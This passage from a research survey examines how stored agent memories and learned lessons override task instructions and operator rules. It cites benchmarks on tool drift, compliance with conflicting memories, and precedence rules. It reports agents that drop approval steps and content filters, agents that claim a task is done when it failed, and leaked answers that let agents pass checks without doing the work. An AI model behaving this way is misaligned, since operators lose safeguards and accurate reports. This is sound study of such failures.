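Rescue is the share of pairings in which the run fails without memory and succeeds with it. Harm is the reverse, and Rescue minus Harm is the change in the success rate. On 50 tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, related history gave a Rescue of 3.4% and a Harm of 2.5%, averaged over the five systems. With unrelated tasks added, Rescue was 3.2% and Harm 3.7%. The average success rate was 94.0% without memory, 94.9% with related history and 93.5% with unrelated tasks added. With only 50 tasks, differences this small are uncertain.

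Harm also includes chance failures, since two sets of runs without memory would differ on some tasks too. To find failures that memory had caused, the researchers took the 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory and read the records of the runs that failed with it. They counted a failure only if a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision or edit, and found 115. That is about one in thirty of the 3,420 runs with memory on these tasks (five systems, three kinds of history and three runs of each task).

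Chen and colleagues sorted the failures into four types, and one failure could belong to several:

- Compatibility mismatch: the agent adopts a memory whose assumptions don't hold for the current task. This was most frequent when the history contained only related tasks.
- Misapplied transfer: the agent applies an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage. This was the most common type with every kind of history, and it happened repeatedly even after the agent had found the right files.
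- Scope expansion: the agent extends an old solution beyond what the current task needs. Its frequency was similar with all three kinds of history.
- Failure to revise: the agent keeps an edit that came from memory despite evidence against it. This was the least common type, and it occurred most often with the longest histories.

Unrelated notes cause only part of the problem. Compatibility mismatches were most common when every note came from a related task, so better retrieval would not have prevented them.

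The paper defines scope expansion but doesn't work through an example. A coding record it prints for another purpose contains an edit that resembles it. The task was to add an option to `xarray.where`, a function in a Python data library, so that users could choose whether to keep metadata such as units. The agent also changed the internal code of two existing methods with the same name, which already kept metadata by default. After the change, they lost the metadata whenever users didn't specify the option. A test failed, and the agent restored the old default.

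No memory had caused that edit, but the notes a system might draw from it differ in scope. Among the paper's illustrations, one system's entry covers how "the existing where methods" should treat an unspecified option. Another's specifies only that `where` should keep the metadata when the option is unspecified, so it could equally apply to the standalone function. In an invented example, a later task is to fix one function that loses units, in a library where several others drop them by design. An agent with the broader entry might change them all. The requested fix would work, but the extra changes would break behaviour that nobody had complained about. Existing tests would catch some of these changes, as they did in the record, but only where a test covers the old behaviour.

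### Preferences that become tool settings

Personal preferences can have the same effect on unrelated work. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who likes to skim novels. The task is to merge a large catalog into a live system, using a tool with a setting for how thoroughly to validate the data. The reading habit is irrelevant to that setting, but a model that has it in memory may choose quick validation over comprehensive validation because of it. They call this memory-induced tool drift.

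Their benchmark has 105 invented scenarios from fields such as healthcare, finance and software infrastructure. The stored memories describe everyday episodes that reflect one of five tendencies: impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, and self-reliance. Each scenario has a set $P^*$ of settings that matter to the task. The model makes the tool call with no memories, with neutral memories of similar length and detail, and with biased memories. For the neutral or biased condition $c$, let $D_c$ be the settings that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. The measure is

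$$r_c = \frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|}, \qquad \Delta = r_{\text{biased}} - r_{\text{neutral}}$$

averaged over five trials. The subtraction removes changes that any added memories would cause. For example, GPT-5.4 degraded 50% of the critical settings with biased memories and 7% with neutral ones, so its drift was 43 points.

All eight models drifted, by 33 to 78 percentage points. Biased memories degraded 38% to 83% of the settings, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The models date from 2024 to early 2026, so newer ones may behave differently. Each setting was compared with the model's own choice without memory, not with a value in the request, so a setting can drift even if the user never mentioned it. Guidance that fills a gap in the task prompt can therefore do harm. For example, the user may have left out validation because they assumed a professional would do it properly.

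In these tests, the system prompt contained the full memories, and the model could see that they concerned novels or holidays. Real memory systems often remove that information. Dabas and colleagues had a simulated user mention the same preferences in conversation, then used one of three memory frameworks (Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem) to select what to store and retrieve. The frameworks often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general directive. A remark about skimming novels might become "prefers quick options", and a search could then retrieve it for the catalog job because both texts contain "quick". The model would then receive an instruction with no sign that it was about reading. Drift remained well above the neutral level with all three frameworks.

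Shared vocabulary explains some of the effect. The experimenters gave each scenario biased memories from another, so that the memories shared no words with the request or the setting's values. Drift fell only from 74 to 63 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4. Adding neutral memories helped little, since even a small share of biased ones could produce nearly the full drift.

Some of the affected settings are safeguards. The memories about self-reliance affect approval steps, and those about risk affect rollbacks and the checks on encrypted connections. An operator may have a rule about any of these. To see whether real tools have such settings, the researchers scanned the published descriptions of 6,062 tools and flagged 608, about 10%. They then ran the same stress test on copies of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, with GPT-5.2 as the model, and found drift in 42 of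 the flagged tools and 3 of the others. Weighting these results by how common each group is suggests that roughly 14% of the tools are susceptible and that the scan missed more than a third of those, though the second estimate rests on only three cases out of 50. In one test, a new code project subject to US health privacy law went from private to public. In another, a search tool for a school programme lost its content filter.

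These rates measure susceptibility, not how often drift happens in ordinary use. An automated process rewrote each scenario over up to four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the best attempt after a human check. Each test also involved only one call to one tool. Someone with access to an assistant's memory could exploit the effect, but the preferences in the study were harmless in themselves.

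### A leaked answer becomes a rule

The rules of a benchmark limit what an agent may know as well as what it may do. A memory can carry forbidden knowledge from one task to the next. The "N/A" lesson in *Hippo*, which made the agent fail three related GitLab tasks, is a case of this. It involves several steps, each of which looks reasonable in isolation:

1. The agent attempts a question whose reference answer is "N/A". In one recorded attempt, apparently at this question, it looked at a list of projects, noted that a further check remained, and stopped with an empty response.
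2. The benchmark's evaluator compares the response loosely with "N/A" and accepts it.
3. The component that writes lessons receives a success and the reference answer. It can write down the conclusion, but the attempt contains no complete procedure for reaching it.
4. A similarity search retrieves the lesson for questions with nearly the same wording and different answers.
5. The agent returns "N/A" without doing the search that would have found the repositories.

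The later version of the system includes a judge, a model that reads each attempt and assesses whether a success was deserved. It flagged 412 of 7,937 accepted attempts (about 5%) as lucky. In 193 of these, the reference answer contained "N/A", and in all but one of those 193 the agent had given no final response. Two human annotators checked a sample and confirmed 86 of the 94 flagged attempts on which they reached a clear verdict.

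The later version solved the same three tasks with a lesson that contained a procedure, but it had changed two things at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. One change was to withhold the reference answer from the lesson writer, but this separation is incomplete. The judge still sees the reference and passes a written diagnosis to the lesson writer. *Hippo* acknowledges that a diagnosis can contain values taken from the reference.

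A lesson like this both corrupts the evaluation and misleads the agent because it replaces a search with the result of an earlier one. Suppose the agent retrieves the lesson on $n$ later tasks and the leaked answer is correct for $k$ of them. If it follows the lesson, it scores $k/n$ on these tasks, whatever its ability. In the GitLab case, $k$ was 0 and $n$ was 3. If the three answers had also been "N/A", the agent would have scored perfectly and the memory system would have looked excellent. In both cases, the score depends on how often the benchmark repeats an answer, and the agent has learned nothing it could use on a new question.

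The comparison with other memory systems has a related weakness. On WebArena, the benchmark of web tasks that includes the GitLab questions, the experimenters also gave the reference answers to ReasoningBank and to Agent Workflow Memory, which stores reusable routines. The original versions of both relied on a model's judgement of whether an attempt had succeeded. Giving all three systems the answers makes the comparison fairer, but a deployed assistant has no answer key, so the scores may not carry over to ordinary use.

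Chen and colleagues designed their coding benchmark to prevent this. With unrestricted web access, their agent often found the published fix for a bug and solved 93.3% of the tasks without any memory. With such sources blocked, it solved 73.2%. They also blocked these sources during the earlier tasks, because an agent could otherwise have looked up a fix there, stored it, and used it in the final task without breaking the rule. Human reviewers removed earlier tasks that gave away a solution.

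### How learning from success can wear down a rule

A success label records only what the evaluator checked, and a user's approval records only what the user noticed. An operator's rule can lie outside both. Suppose an operator requires the assistant to ask for confirmation before it changes a booking, and users prefer conversations that skip this step. Let $v$ be the share of conversations in which the assistant skips it, and let $s_v$ and $s_c$ be the chances of approval with the step skipped and with it followed. Among the approved conversations, the odds that the assistant skipped the step are

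$$\frac{v}{1-v}\cdot\frac{s_v}{s_c}$$

If the assistant stores approved conversations as examples and its later behaviour matches them, the odds that it skips confirmation grow by a factor of $s_v/s_c$ each round. Suppose 10% of conversations skip confirmation at first, and the approval rate is 90% for those and 60% for the rest. The share that skip it is then 14% after one round and 46% after five. These numbers are invented, and real systems won't copy their examples so exactly, but they show that an assistant can gradually stop following a rule even if no lesson contradicts it and nobody wants to remove it.

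The closest test of this among the studies here is an experiment in *Hippo* that replaced the judge with the benchmark's plain success and failure labels. The system then treated lucky attempts as good examples. Success rates fell on all five websites in the benchmark, and they fell most where lucky successes were most common:

| Website | Accepted attempts that the judge flagged as lucky | Fall in success rate without the judge |
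|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 2.0% | 1.8 points |
| Shopping admin | 2.4% | 1.8 points |
| GitLab | 4.9% | 3.5 points |
| Shopping | 5.8% | 3.5 points |
| Map | 14.0% | 8.5 points |

The first column is derived from the counts in the paper. The pattern fits the idea that learning from lucky successes weakened the standard of finishing a search before reporting that nothing exists. However, there are only five websites, and the change also removed the judge's written diagnoses of failed attempts, which may help most on the websites with many lucky successes.

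The experiment also concerned a working habit rather than an operator's written rule. An explicit rule that stays in the prompt might resist this pressure better, but the tool-drift results suggest that it could still be vulnerable where it leaves room for judgement. In those results, a stored preference for acting independently can make an agent drop an approval step it would otherwise have included.

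Under the formula, a rule erodes only if breaking it makes approval more likely, so a rule that users value or an evaluator checks should hold. The rules most at risk are those that require confirmation steps, thorough validation or refusing to guess, because following them takes time or withholds something the user wanted, and the benefit is often invisible in that conversation. Even a penalty protects a rule only if the component that writes the lessons can connect the penalty to the violation. ACE's Reflector could not do this for the `complete_task` lesson.

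## Why does a model follow guidance that contradicts its task?

Most of the experiments so far compared final results, so they show that guidance displaced a task requirement but not when during the run this happened. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, compared the runs of web agents step by step. They split the effect of a stored memory into three stages:

- Entry: the memory changes the first action that it could affect.
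- Propagation: the change carries forward into later actions.
- Recovery: the agent gets back to a path that completes the task.

In one task, an agent has to review a product on a shopping site using the form on the product page. A wrong memory contains advice to use the account dashboard instead and a warning that the product-page form often fails to load. If the agent opens the dashboard first, the memory has affected the run. If it keeps searching there for a form, the error has propagated. It can recover only by going to the product page despite the warning.

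### Paired runs on two testbeds

The agent attempted each task once without memory and once for each combination of memory and schedule, always from the same starting state. The model always produced its most probable output, so differences between runs came almost entirely from the memory. Each memory was helpful, conflicting (plausible but wrong for the task), or a control taken from a different task on the same website. Helpful and conflicting memories had the same layout of dos and don'ts and nearly the same length.

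| Schedule | When the agent has the memory | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Early | At the first step only | Entry |
| Persistent | At every step | Propagation, by comparison with early |
| Late | From the third step on | Whether a course already taken resists new guidance |

The first testbed was a set of 77 tasks from WebArena, where a typical run takes about seven steps. The second was MemTrapBench, which the researchers built, with 231 browser tasks and a median of 15 steps. Each of its tasks has a correct route and a tempting wrong one. For example, the agent must send a refund to a particular destination, but the memory contains advice to click a prominent orange button without choosing one. In another group of tasks, the site returns an error after the wrong action, and the memory contains advice to ignore it. One of the other two groups hides a route behind an "Advanced" switch,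 and the other uses a memory that mentions a label missing from the page.

### How often agents comply, and what it costs

An agent can depart from its no-memory run without following the memory. On WebArena, an LLM judge therefore compared the first actions of the paired runs and decided whether the agent had begun to carry out the memory's recommendation. The compliance rate is the share of tasks on which it had. Let $C$ be the set of those tasks, and let $y_i^0$ and $y_i^c$ be 1 if the agent completes task $i$ without memory and with conflicting memory, and 0 if it fails. Then

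$$\text{damage per compliance} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\left(y_i^0 - y_i^c\right)$$

When the conflicting memory was present at every step, Qwen3.5-27B complied with it on 51 of the 77 tasks (66%). The model succeeded on 25 of those 51 tasks without memory (49.0%) and on 12 with it (23.5%), so the damage is 25.5 percentage points. Comparing the same 51 tasks matters because a model might comply more often on tasks it would have failed anyway.

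Results for all five models, with the task counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Model | Compliance rate | Success without memory | Success with conflicting memory | Damage in points (95% interval) | Net tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 (−10.6 to 14.9) | 1 of 47 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 (−4.8 to 19.1) | 3 of 42 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 (−3.8 to 22.6) | 5 of 53 |
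| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 (3.7 to 33.3) | 10 of 54 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 (11.8 to 39.2) | 13 of 51 |

The success columns cover only the tasks on which each model complied. All five models complied at similar rates, and their success rates afterwards were between 17% and 31%. Models that started with higher success rates therefore fell further, which the paper calls the compliance trap.

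Repeated exposure made the harm worse. For Qwen3.5-27B, the persistent schedule did 2.4 times as much damage as the early one. With persistent conflicting memory, the two Qwen3.5 models returned to their no-memory path in about 13% of the runs that had left it, compared with 31% to 32% for the two Gemma-4 models. On MemTrapBench, three models returned to the no-memory path in 45% to 61% of runs but completed only 1.3% of the tasks. Chen, Bai and Yuille point out that an early mistake, such as submitting the wrong form, is often irreversible. Success was also low on the no-memory path itself, at 11% to 23% of those tasks.

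The first step matters more on WebArena than on MemTrapBench. On MemTrapBench, conflicting memory changed the first action in only 0.4% to 7.8% of runs, because those memories describe a strategy that the agent can't act on until it reaches the relevant page. Conflicting memory also does little harm in very short tasks. On a third benchmark, whose runs take only two or three steps, persistent conflicting memory lowered performance by at most 2.9 points.

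### Relevant memories can still be wrong for the task

Inserting only memories relevant to the task brought no benefit in a test that Chen, Bai and Yuille ran before their main experiments. The test covered 684 WebArena tasks and used memories that a system had generated from earlier runs, not deliberately wrong ones. Without a filter, memory lowered the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B by 1.9 points and raised that of Qwen3.5-27B by 1.7. With a filter that required a minimum relevance score, memory lowered the rates by 2.3 and 1.7 points, respectively. Neither filtered result differs reliably from zero, so the filter may not have done harm.

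A relevance score measures whether a memory concerns the same kind of work. The shopping memory about the dashboard would pass easily because it is about writing a review. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrapBench*, a different benchmark with the same name, tested memories that were mostly also correct in their original setting. One history requires outputs for a production system to follow a strict XML template. The user then asks for a voltage as a plain number, for a quick local check that is explicitly not for production. A model answers `11.84` without the history but returns the full XML with it.

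All five memory strategies that Wang and colleagues tested lowered the average score by at least 10 points on each of two models. Extra text alone doesn't explain the drop, because on a subset of tasks like the XML one, the score was 92.3% without memory, 94.4% with a history that contained no trap and 31.1% with the trap. These results show that a memory can be accurate and relevant and still carry a requirement that ended with the earlier job. However, a language model wrote the dialogues to mislead, so the results don't measure how often such histories come up in practice.

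### Do stronger models lose more?

Stronger models lose more points partly because they start with higher scores. On MemTrapBench, success with persistent conflicting memory fell from 10.8% to 1.3% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 12.1% to 1.3% for Gemma-4-26B, from 22.5% to 1.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 32.9% to 6.9% for Gemini-3-Flash. Each model lost most of its original success rate, so the drop in points was larger for models that started higher. An operator therefore loses more performance by giving a bad lesson to a stronger model, but the larger drop doesn't mean that the stronger model is more easily misled.

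The WebArena figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Three of the five intervals include zero, and for the smallest model the effect is a net loss of only one task. The paper gives an interval for each model but no test of the differences between models. The 77 tasks were chosen because early memory, helpful or conflicting, had changed their outcome on Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.5-27B, and both models also appear in the results. This selection inflates the effect, especially for those two models. Gemini-3-Flash was not used to select tasks and still lost 18.5 points, so its result is probably the best evidence in the table.

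The researchers wrote the conflicting WebArena memories by hand and made them all wrong, so the results measure how much damage a wrong memory does, not how often a system would write one. With system-generated memories and no filter, the larger Qwen3.5 model gained while the smaller one lost, the opposite of the claim. In the older Gemma-3 family, under similar conditions, the largest model lost 3.4 points and the smallest gained 1.0, so size alone doesn't predict the effect of system-generated memories.

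*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) reports an independent experiment that avoids the problem of unequal starting points. Four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, received the correct current value together with an outdated note. For example, the calendar listed a meeting in Room B and the note listed it in Room A. Without the note, every model was right at least 98% of the time. The smallest model followed a plain outdated note in 19% of cases, and the other three almost never did. In the most misleading version, the note appeared newer than the calendar entry, and the smallest model followed it 63% of the time while the largest always did.

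The larger models were better at ignoring an old note but worse at ignoring one with a recent date. In a separate test they read the dates correctly, which fits the explanation that they trusted the note because of its date. Even the larger models were small, they chose among only three options, and the notes contained facts rather than instructions. But a playbook entry is usually newer than the operator's standing instructions, so a developer who adds dates to lessons should check that the dates don't give old advice extra weight.

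### What makes wrong guidance easy to follow

Guidance influences a model most when the model has no firm plan. Chen, Bai and Yuille split the WebArena tasks by whether the agent had committed to a strategy when run without memory. Averaged over four models, agents adopted conflicting memory on 86% of tasks without a clear strategy and on 43% of those with one. They adopted helpful memory less often (55% and 35%), partly because it often recommended what the agent would have done anyway, while a wrong memory always offers something new. Similarly, in the tool-drift results, models used preferences to fill in settings that the user had left open.

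The agent must also be able to carry out the advice. In a follow-up on 32 MemTrapBench tasks, replacing the button names and other page details in the conflicting memory with invented ones reduced the damage by 30 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 23 for Gemma-4-26B. Precise, usable instructions are normally a sign of a good lesson, but they also make a wrong one more harmful. Placing the wrong memory among three others written for different tasks reduced the damage by another 20 points for Qwen3.5-27B. For Gemma-4-26B, the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.

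Moving the memory from the system prompt to the end of each page observation changed the damage from conflicting memories by at most half a point, but it reduced the gain from helpful ones by 4 to 16 points. A warning to verify the memory before acting did not help models tell good advice from bad. It made Qwen3.5-27B more reluctant to follow any memory, which reduced the damage from conflicting memories by 17.2 points and the gain from helpful ones by 11.0.

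Some of this behaviour looks like copying. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which studies unsafe actions caused by misleading memories, describes agents that repeat a stored workflow to finish the task or reuse an explanation of one past outcome as a general rule. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured copying more directly. An agent successfully used a small calendar, task or mail service, then received a similar task after the service had changed without notice. In one case, the field `attendees` had been renamed `guests`. Agents often still wrote `attendees`, although the current tool definition listed `guests`, and the service accepted the call and stored an event with no participants.

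With complete documentation available, agents that had not done the earlier task succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of change. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 26% to 49% of the time, and in almost all their failed runs they reported that the task was done. These experienced agents searched the documentation before their first write in at most 6% of runs. Their earlier success led them to reuse a call they had learned and skip the check that would have shown it was outdated.

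In the same study, agents succeeded 46% of the time after a change when they had done the earlier task themselves, and 58% when the researchers had written the earlier exchange for them. Success rose to 88% if the written exchange included a step that checked the stored result, because the agents copied the check. Hand-written memories can therefore understate the harm as well as overstate it. Chen, Bai and Yuille wrote memories that were always wrong, which overstates how often guidance misleads, but a system's own records may contain less checking than a careful researcher would include.

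### What happens inside the model

When a model follows the wrong instruction, it may have failed to detect the conflict, or it may have detected the conflict but resolved it the wrong way. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of either failure in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. They used 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as JSON and plain English, with one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Programs checked which requirement the output satisfied.

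All eight models could meet these requirements, succeeding at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. With a conflict, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the most compliant model. Llama-3.1-8B was less likely to follow an instruction in the system prompt than the same instruction in a user message that contained both conflicting instructions. Most responses that overrode an instruction didn't mention the contradiction. For six of the eight models, at most 6.3% of responses mentioned it.

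The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the winner from the activations $h$ by checking whether $w^\top h + b$ is positive. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe at the last token of the prompt, before any output, was right 97% of the time, with both outcomes weighted equally. Some conflicts are predictable without looking inside the model, so the proper comparison is a classifier given only the pair of requirements, the wording and which side had which requirement. That classifier reached 80%. The best probes for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 95% and 93%, against 75% and 77% for the comparison. Those two probes used tokens the model had already generated, so only the Llama probe clearly predicts the winner in advance.

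So even a model that nearly always follows the user over the system prompt has a signal that separates those cases from the few in which it follows the system prompt. The signal tracks which one the model follows, but it doesn't show that the model represents the system prompt as having higher authority and then disregards it.

To test whether such a signal affects the output, the researchers changed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B during generation:

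$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the average direction of four probes, each trained on one conflict, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At the best setting, the share of coherent responses that followed the system prompt rose from 0.132 to 0.530. The test covered only four conflicts, each in both directions. Of these eight combinations, six exceeded 0.65 and two did not move. One of the two that did not move had JSON in the system prompt and plain English in the user's message, the case most like an operator's answer format.

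Steering also had side effects. One response avoided the forbidden past tense by switching to the future and no longer answered the question properly. The direction that separated the outcomes best raised compliance only to 0.156, so a direction that predicts the outcome well doesn't necessarily control it well. An earlier attempt in *Who is In Charge?* (2025) also changed how a model followed instructions, but not consistently in favour of the system prompt.

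### From user conflicts to learned guidance

These results apply only partly to learned guidance. A lesson such as "explain the reasoning" can contradict a format rule as directly as a user can, and the model has to resolve either conflict within one sequence of tokens. Activations could therefore plausibly also predict whether the model will follow a lesson or the task prompt, but no experiment here tested that.

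Systems such as ReasoningBank put their lessons in the system prompt, next to the operator's instructions, so the model can't use the role label to decide which takes priority. This is closer to a conflict between two instructions in the same message than to one between the system prompt and the user. Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured how models behaved in the same-message case, but they trained their probes on conflicts between the system prompt and the user.

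A detector built on format conflicts might miss a lesson that widens the scope. On Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, a probe trained on one category of requirement did little better than chance on another, with average accuracies of 50% and 56%. The requirements tested all concern format, wording, style or other surface features that a program can check. Scope conflicts may also lack two explicit sentences to compare. In the airline task, the prompt contained no instruction to keep counting the airlines that the learned rule wrongly excluded.

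Finally, each of these tests was a single exchange, while an agent sees the same lesson at every step, along with the results of its earlier actions. An earlier success can lead the agent to repeat an action even after it notices a conflict with the current tool definition. Xu and colleagues recorded a GLM-5.3-Flash run in which the agent noted that the definition no longer listed a field called `duration_minutes` but used the field anyway, reasoning that "The tool accepted duration_minutes before."

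## Does it help to tell the model that the task comes first?

The simplest defence against guidance that is wrong for the task is a precedence rule, which tells the model what instruction to follow when two conflict. It takes a sentence or two in the wrapper, and several products already have one. Few experiments have compared the same prompt with and without such a rule. In one that did, adding the rule had little effect, whereas changing the worked examples made a large difference.

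### Four published rules

*Work2Skill* (2026) describes a system that records a person doing a job on a desktop computer and has an agent write a skill from the recording. For a later job, the system adds the skill to the end of the system prompt, under a short wrapper that calls it "advisory guidance" and states that "the user's task instruction remains authoritative". The agent must adapt the skill to the current screen and task. It must not assume that recorded coordinates, names or values still hold, and must verify the result before it finishes.

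LangChain, which makes software for building agents, publishes the memory prompt of its Deep Agents library. These agents keep notes in files and edit them as they work. In the prompt, LangChain warns the agent that a note may be outdated, wrong or written by someone else, and asks it to treat notes as reference material, not as system instructions. If a note conflicts with the user, or with what the agent has verified using its tools, the agent is to follow the user or the verified evidence instead.

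MemberJunction's *Agent Memory Guide* describes a platform that inserts up to five stored notes by default, each with the date it was recorded, along with a policy that sets their order of precedence. The current user message overrides all stored memory. Next come the agent's recent, unvetted notes, followed by notes about the user, notes about the company and global defaults. Within a level, the newest note takes precedence.

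Halo, a customer-service product, ranks ten layers of text. Lessons that support staff save while handling conversations rank third, above the individual agent's instructions, which rank sixth. Material that Halo learns automatically from resolved tickets ranks ninth.

| Clause | *Work2Skill* | LangChain | MemberJunction | Halo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Task instruction above skills | User's request and safety policies above notes | User's message above notes | Staff lessons above agent instructions |
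| Limits on format and scope | Recorded values don't carry over | None beyond the rank | During a run, the agent can store only preferences and context | A lesson can apply to one customer, one company or everyone |
| Verification | Check the result before finishing | Prefer evidence from files and tools | None in the printed policy | None in the ranking |
| Age | Recorded state may no longer hold | Notes may be outdated | Newer notes win | None in the ranking |
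| Conflict | Follow the task instruction | Follow the user and the evidence | Follow the ranking | Follow the higher layer, with one exception |

The rules in the first three columns put the current user above stored text, but none mentions the operator's answer format. This omission doesn't matter in *Work2Skill*'s benchmarks, where the task instruction specifies the whole job, but it would in the invented JSON example, where the operator wrote the format line and the user only asked a question. The note "explain the reasoning" doesn't conflict with anything the user wrote, so a model could follow all three rules and still break the format.

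Ranking the task above learned guidance also has no effect when the guidance covers something the task leaves open. In one of LangChain's examples, a user asks for a code sample in JavaScript, and the agent stores a preference for JavaScript in all such samples. A later request that names no language doesn't conflict with the note, so the note determines the language. The prompt containing this example tells the agent not to store one-time requests, but also to look for the principle behind each correction. The example shows that following the second instruction can easily lead the agent to violate the first.

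MemberJunction tries to limit what notes can contain by letting the agent store only preferences and descriptive context during a run. Behavioural rules need approval from a scheduled process or a human. One of the guide's sample notes records that a user prefers summaries as bullet points. This counts as a preference, but it works as a format rule when the prompt requires JSON.

LangChain's age clause treats a note's age as a reason to doubt it, while MemberJunction's treats a recent date as a reason to trust a note over older ones. MemberJunction says this is deliberate, because a preference the user has just stated should override one from months ago. That makes sense for preferences, but the date on a lesson about how to do a job shows when the system wrote it, not whether it applies now. In Hu and Ramachandran's test, the largest model always followed an outdated note that looked newer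 than the correct value.

Halo's ranking has the opposite weakness. In its own example, a guideline to always offer a 14-day trial overrides an internal document recording that the company ended the trial last month. Its table also makes an exception for Custom Instructions, which are in the seventh layer. According to Halo, they override anything above them because they come later in the prompt. But the top layer holds safety rules that nothing below is supposed to override, so the two statements can't both be true.

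None of these documents compares an agent that has the rule with one that doesn't. *Work2Skill* comes closest. Its skills raised average scores by 4.67 to 10.54 points on one benchmark and 3.11 to 7.50 on another. But all three kinds of guidance in the experiment had the same wrapper, and the baseline had no inserted text, so the experiment can't separate the wrapper's effect from the skill's. The best evidence on a verification clause is still from Chen, Bai and Yuille, whose warning to check a memory before acting on it made one model less likely to follow both good and bad memories.

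### Rules for project instruction files

Coding assistants have more published precedence rules. The assistants read instruction files stored with the code, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. People write most of the text in these files, but agents increasingly add to it. OpenAI's *Customization* suggests asking its coding agent, Codex, to record recurring feedback in AGENTS.md, and Cursor's *Rules* suggests having the agent update a rule after a mistake.

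Cursor and GitHub Copilot rank conflicting instructions differently. Cursor puts team rules first, then project rules, then the individual user's. GitHub's *Response customization* gives personal instructions the highest priority in Copilot, and an older GitHub page puts the repository's second and the organisation's last. A team that uses both products with the same rules could therefore see the same conflict resolved in opposite ways. Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files* gives a longer ranking for Copilot in Microsoft's own editor. Instructions entered or pinned in the chat come first, then files for particular paths, files for the whole repository, AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md files, and finally the organisation's instructions.

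Codex decides precedence by position. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex joins the files from the top of the project down to the current folder, and that closer files override earlier ones because they appear later. Codex stops adding files at a combined limit, 32 KiB by default, so the files it leaves out are the closest ones, which would otherwise have taken precedence.

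Claude Code joins all the instruction files it finds, with the most specific last, but Anthropic warns that if two of them conflict, the model "may pick one arbitrarily". Personal and project rules don't override each other either. Claude Code also keeps notes that the model writes for itself from the user's corrections. Anthropic describes both these notes and the instruction files as context, not enforced configuration. It recommends using a hook, a command that the software runs at a fixed point, to block an action whatever the model decides. OpenAI similarly advises pairing AGENTS.md with hooks and other programs that check the code.

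When the current request conflicts with a file, the AGENTS.md format's rule is that explicit user prompts override everything, as quoted in *Which Source of Truth Does Your Coding Agent Believe?*, a comparison of these products by the vendor Unblocked. As with the memory products, the documentation gives no measurements, so it shows what the makers intend but not how often the models comply.

### Two skills for the same job

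Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, measured compliance directly. Their benchmark, SkillClash, has 16 pairs of skills. Both skills in a pair are for the same kind of text, such as a commit message (the description that accompanies a code change), a bug report or a database query. Each skill has six rules and one worked example, and a program checks every rule. The rules are of four kinds:

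| Kind of rule | Per skill | Commit-message example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 1 | One skill wants the first line to start with "feat:" or "fix:", the other with a ticket number |
| Shared | 1 | Both want a line recording whether the author tested the change |
| Entangled: compatible only with careful arrangement | 1 | One wants a sign-off as the last line, the other wants the message to end with a reference |
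| Exclusive: unaffected by the other skill | 3 | One wants a line on risk, the other a line naming the component |

In the conditions that state a priority, the prompt names one skill as the primary, and that skill's rule is the correct one where the two skills contradict each other. The twelve rules reduce to ten, because the shared rule counts once and an output can't follow both contradictory rules. For every pair, the researchers wrote a reference output that follows all ten. An output that follows only the primary skill gets six of the ten, or 60%.

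Razmara and colleagues put both files in the system prompt and told the models to follow every applicable rule of every loaded skill. They tested five open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters and two stronger ones, Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1. With one skill loaded, the models followed 93 to 99% of its rules. Adding a skill for a different job did not change this, but adding one for the same job lowered the figure to 61 to 62% on all seven models.

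The contradiction explains little of this drop. A model that followed every rule it could would follow all six rules of one skill and five of the other, an average of 92%. A model that followed all the rules of one skill and only the shared rule of the other would average 7 out of 12, or 58%. The measured figure is much closer to 58%. Depending on the model, 45 to 78% of outputs followed all three rules exclusive to one skill and none of the three exclusive to the other, which Razmara and colleagues call takeover. The rules that were not followed conflicted with nothing, and they were explicitly requested in the prompt.

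### What happened when the prompt named a winner

The priority instruction reads "If two loaded skills give conflicting instructions, the skill X takes precedence", followed by a request to obey all the other rules of both. The "apply both" instruction describes the skills as complementary, asks for every rule of both in the same output, and lets the primary skill win only where two rules can't both hold. The table compares these instructions with changes to the files themselves:

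| What the prompt contained | Achievable rules followed, small models | Achievable rules followed, strong models | Fully correct outputs, strong models | Takeover, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two skill files | 58–60% | 59–60% | 1% | 45–78% |
| Two files and the priority instruction | 62–65% | 63–71% | 0–9% | 36–82% |
| Two files and the "apply both" instruction | 69–78% | 88–89% | 21–22% | 0–46% |
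| Two files without their examples | 59–68% | 71% (Qwen3-235B only) | 7% | 7–41% |
| Two files, each ending with an example that follows both | 91–94% (four models) | 90–96% | 60–76% | 1–15% |
| One file listing both sets of rules, with a priority line and no example | 66–79% | 86–90% | 19–30% | 1–16% |
| One merged file by Claude Opus 5.5 | 96–99% | 99% | 91–94% | 0% |

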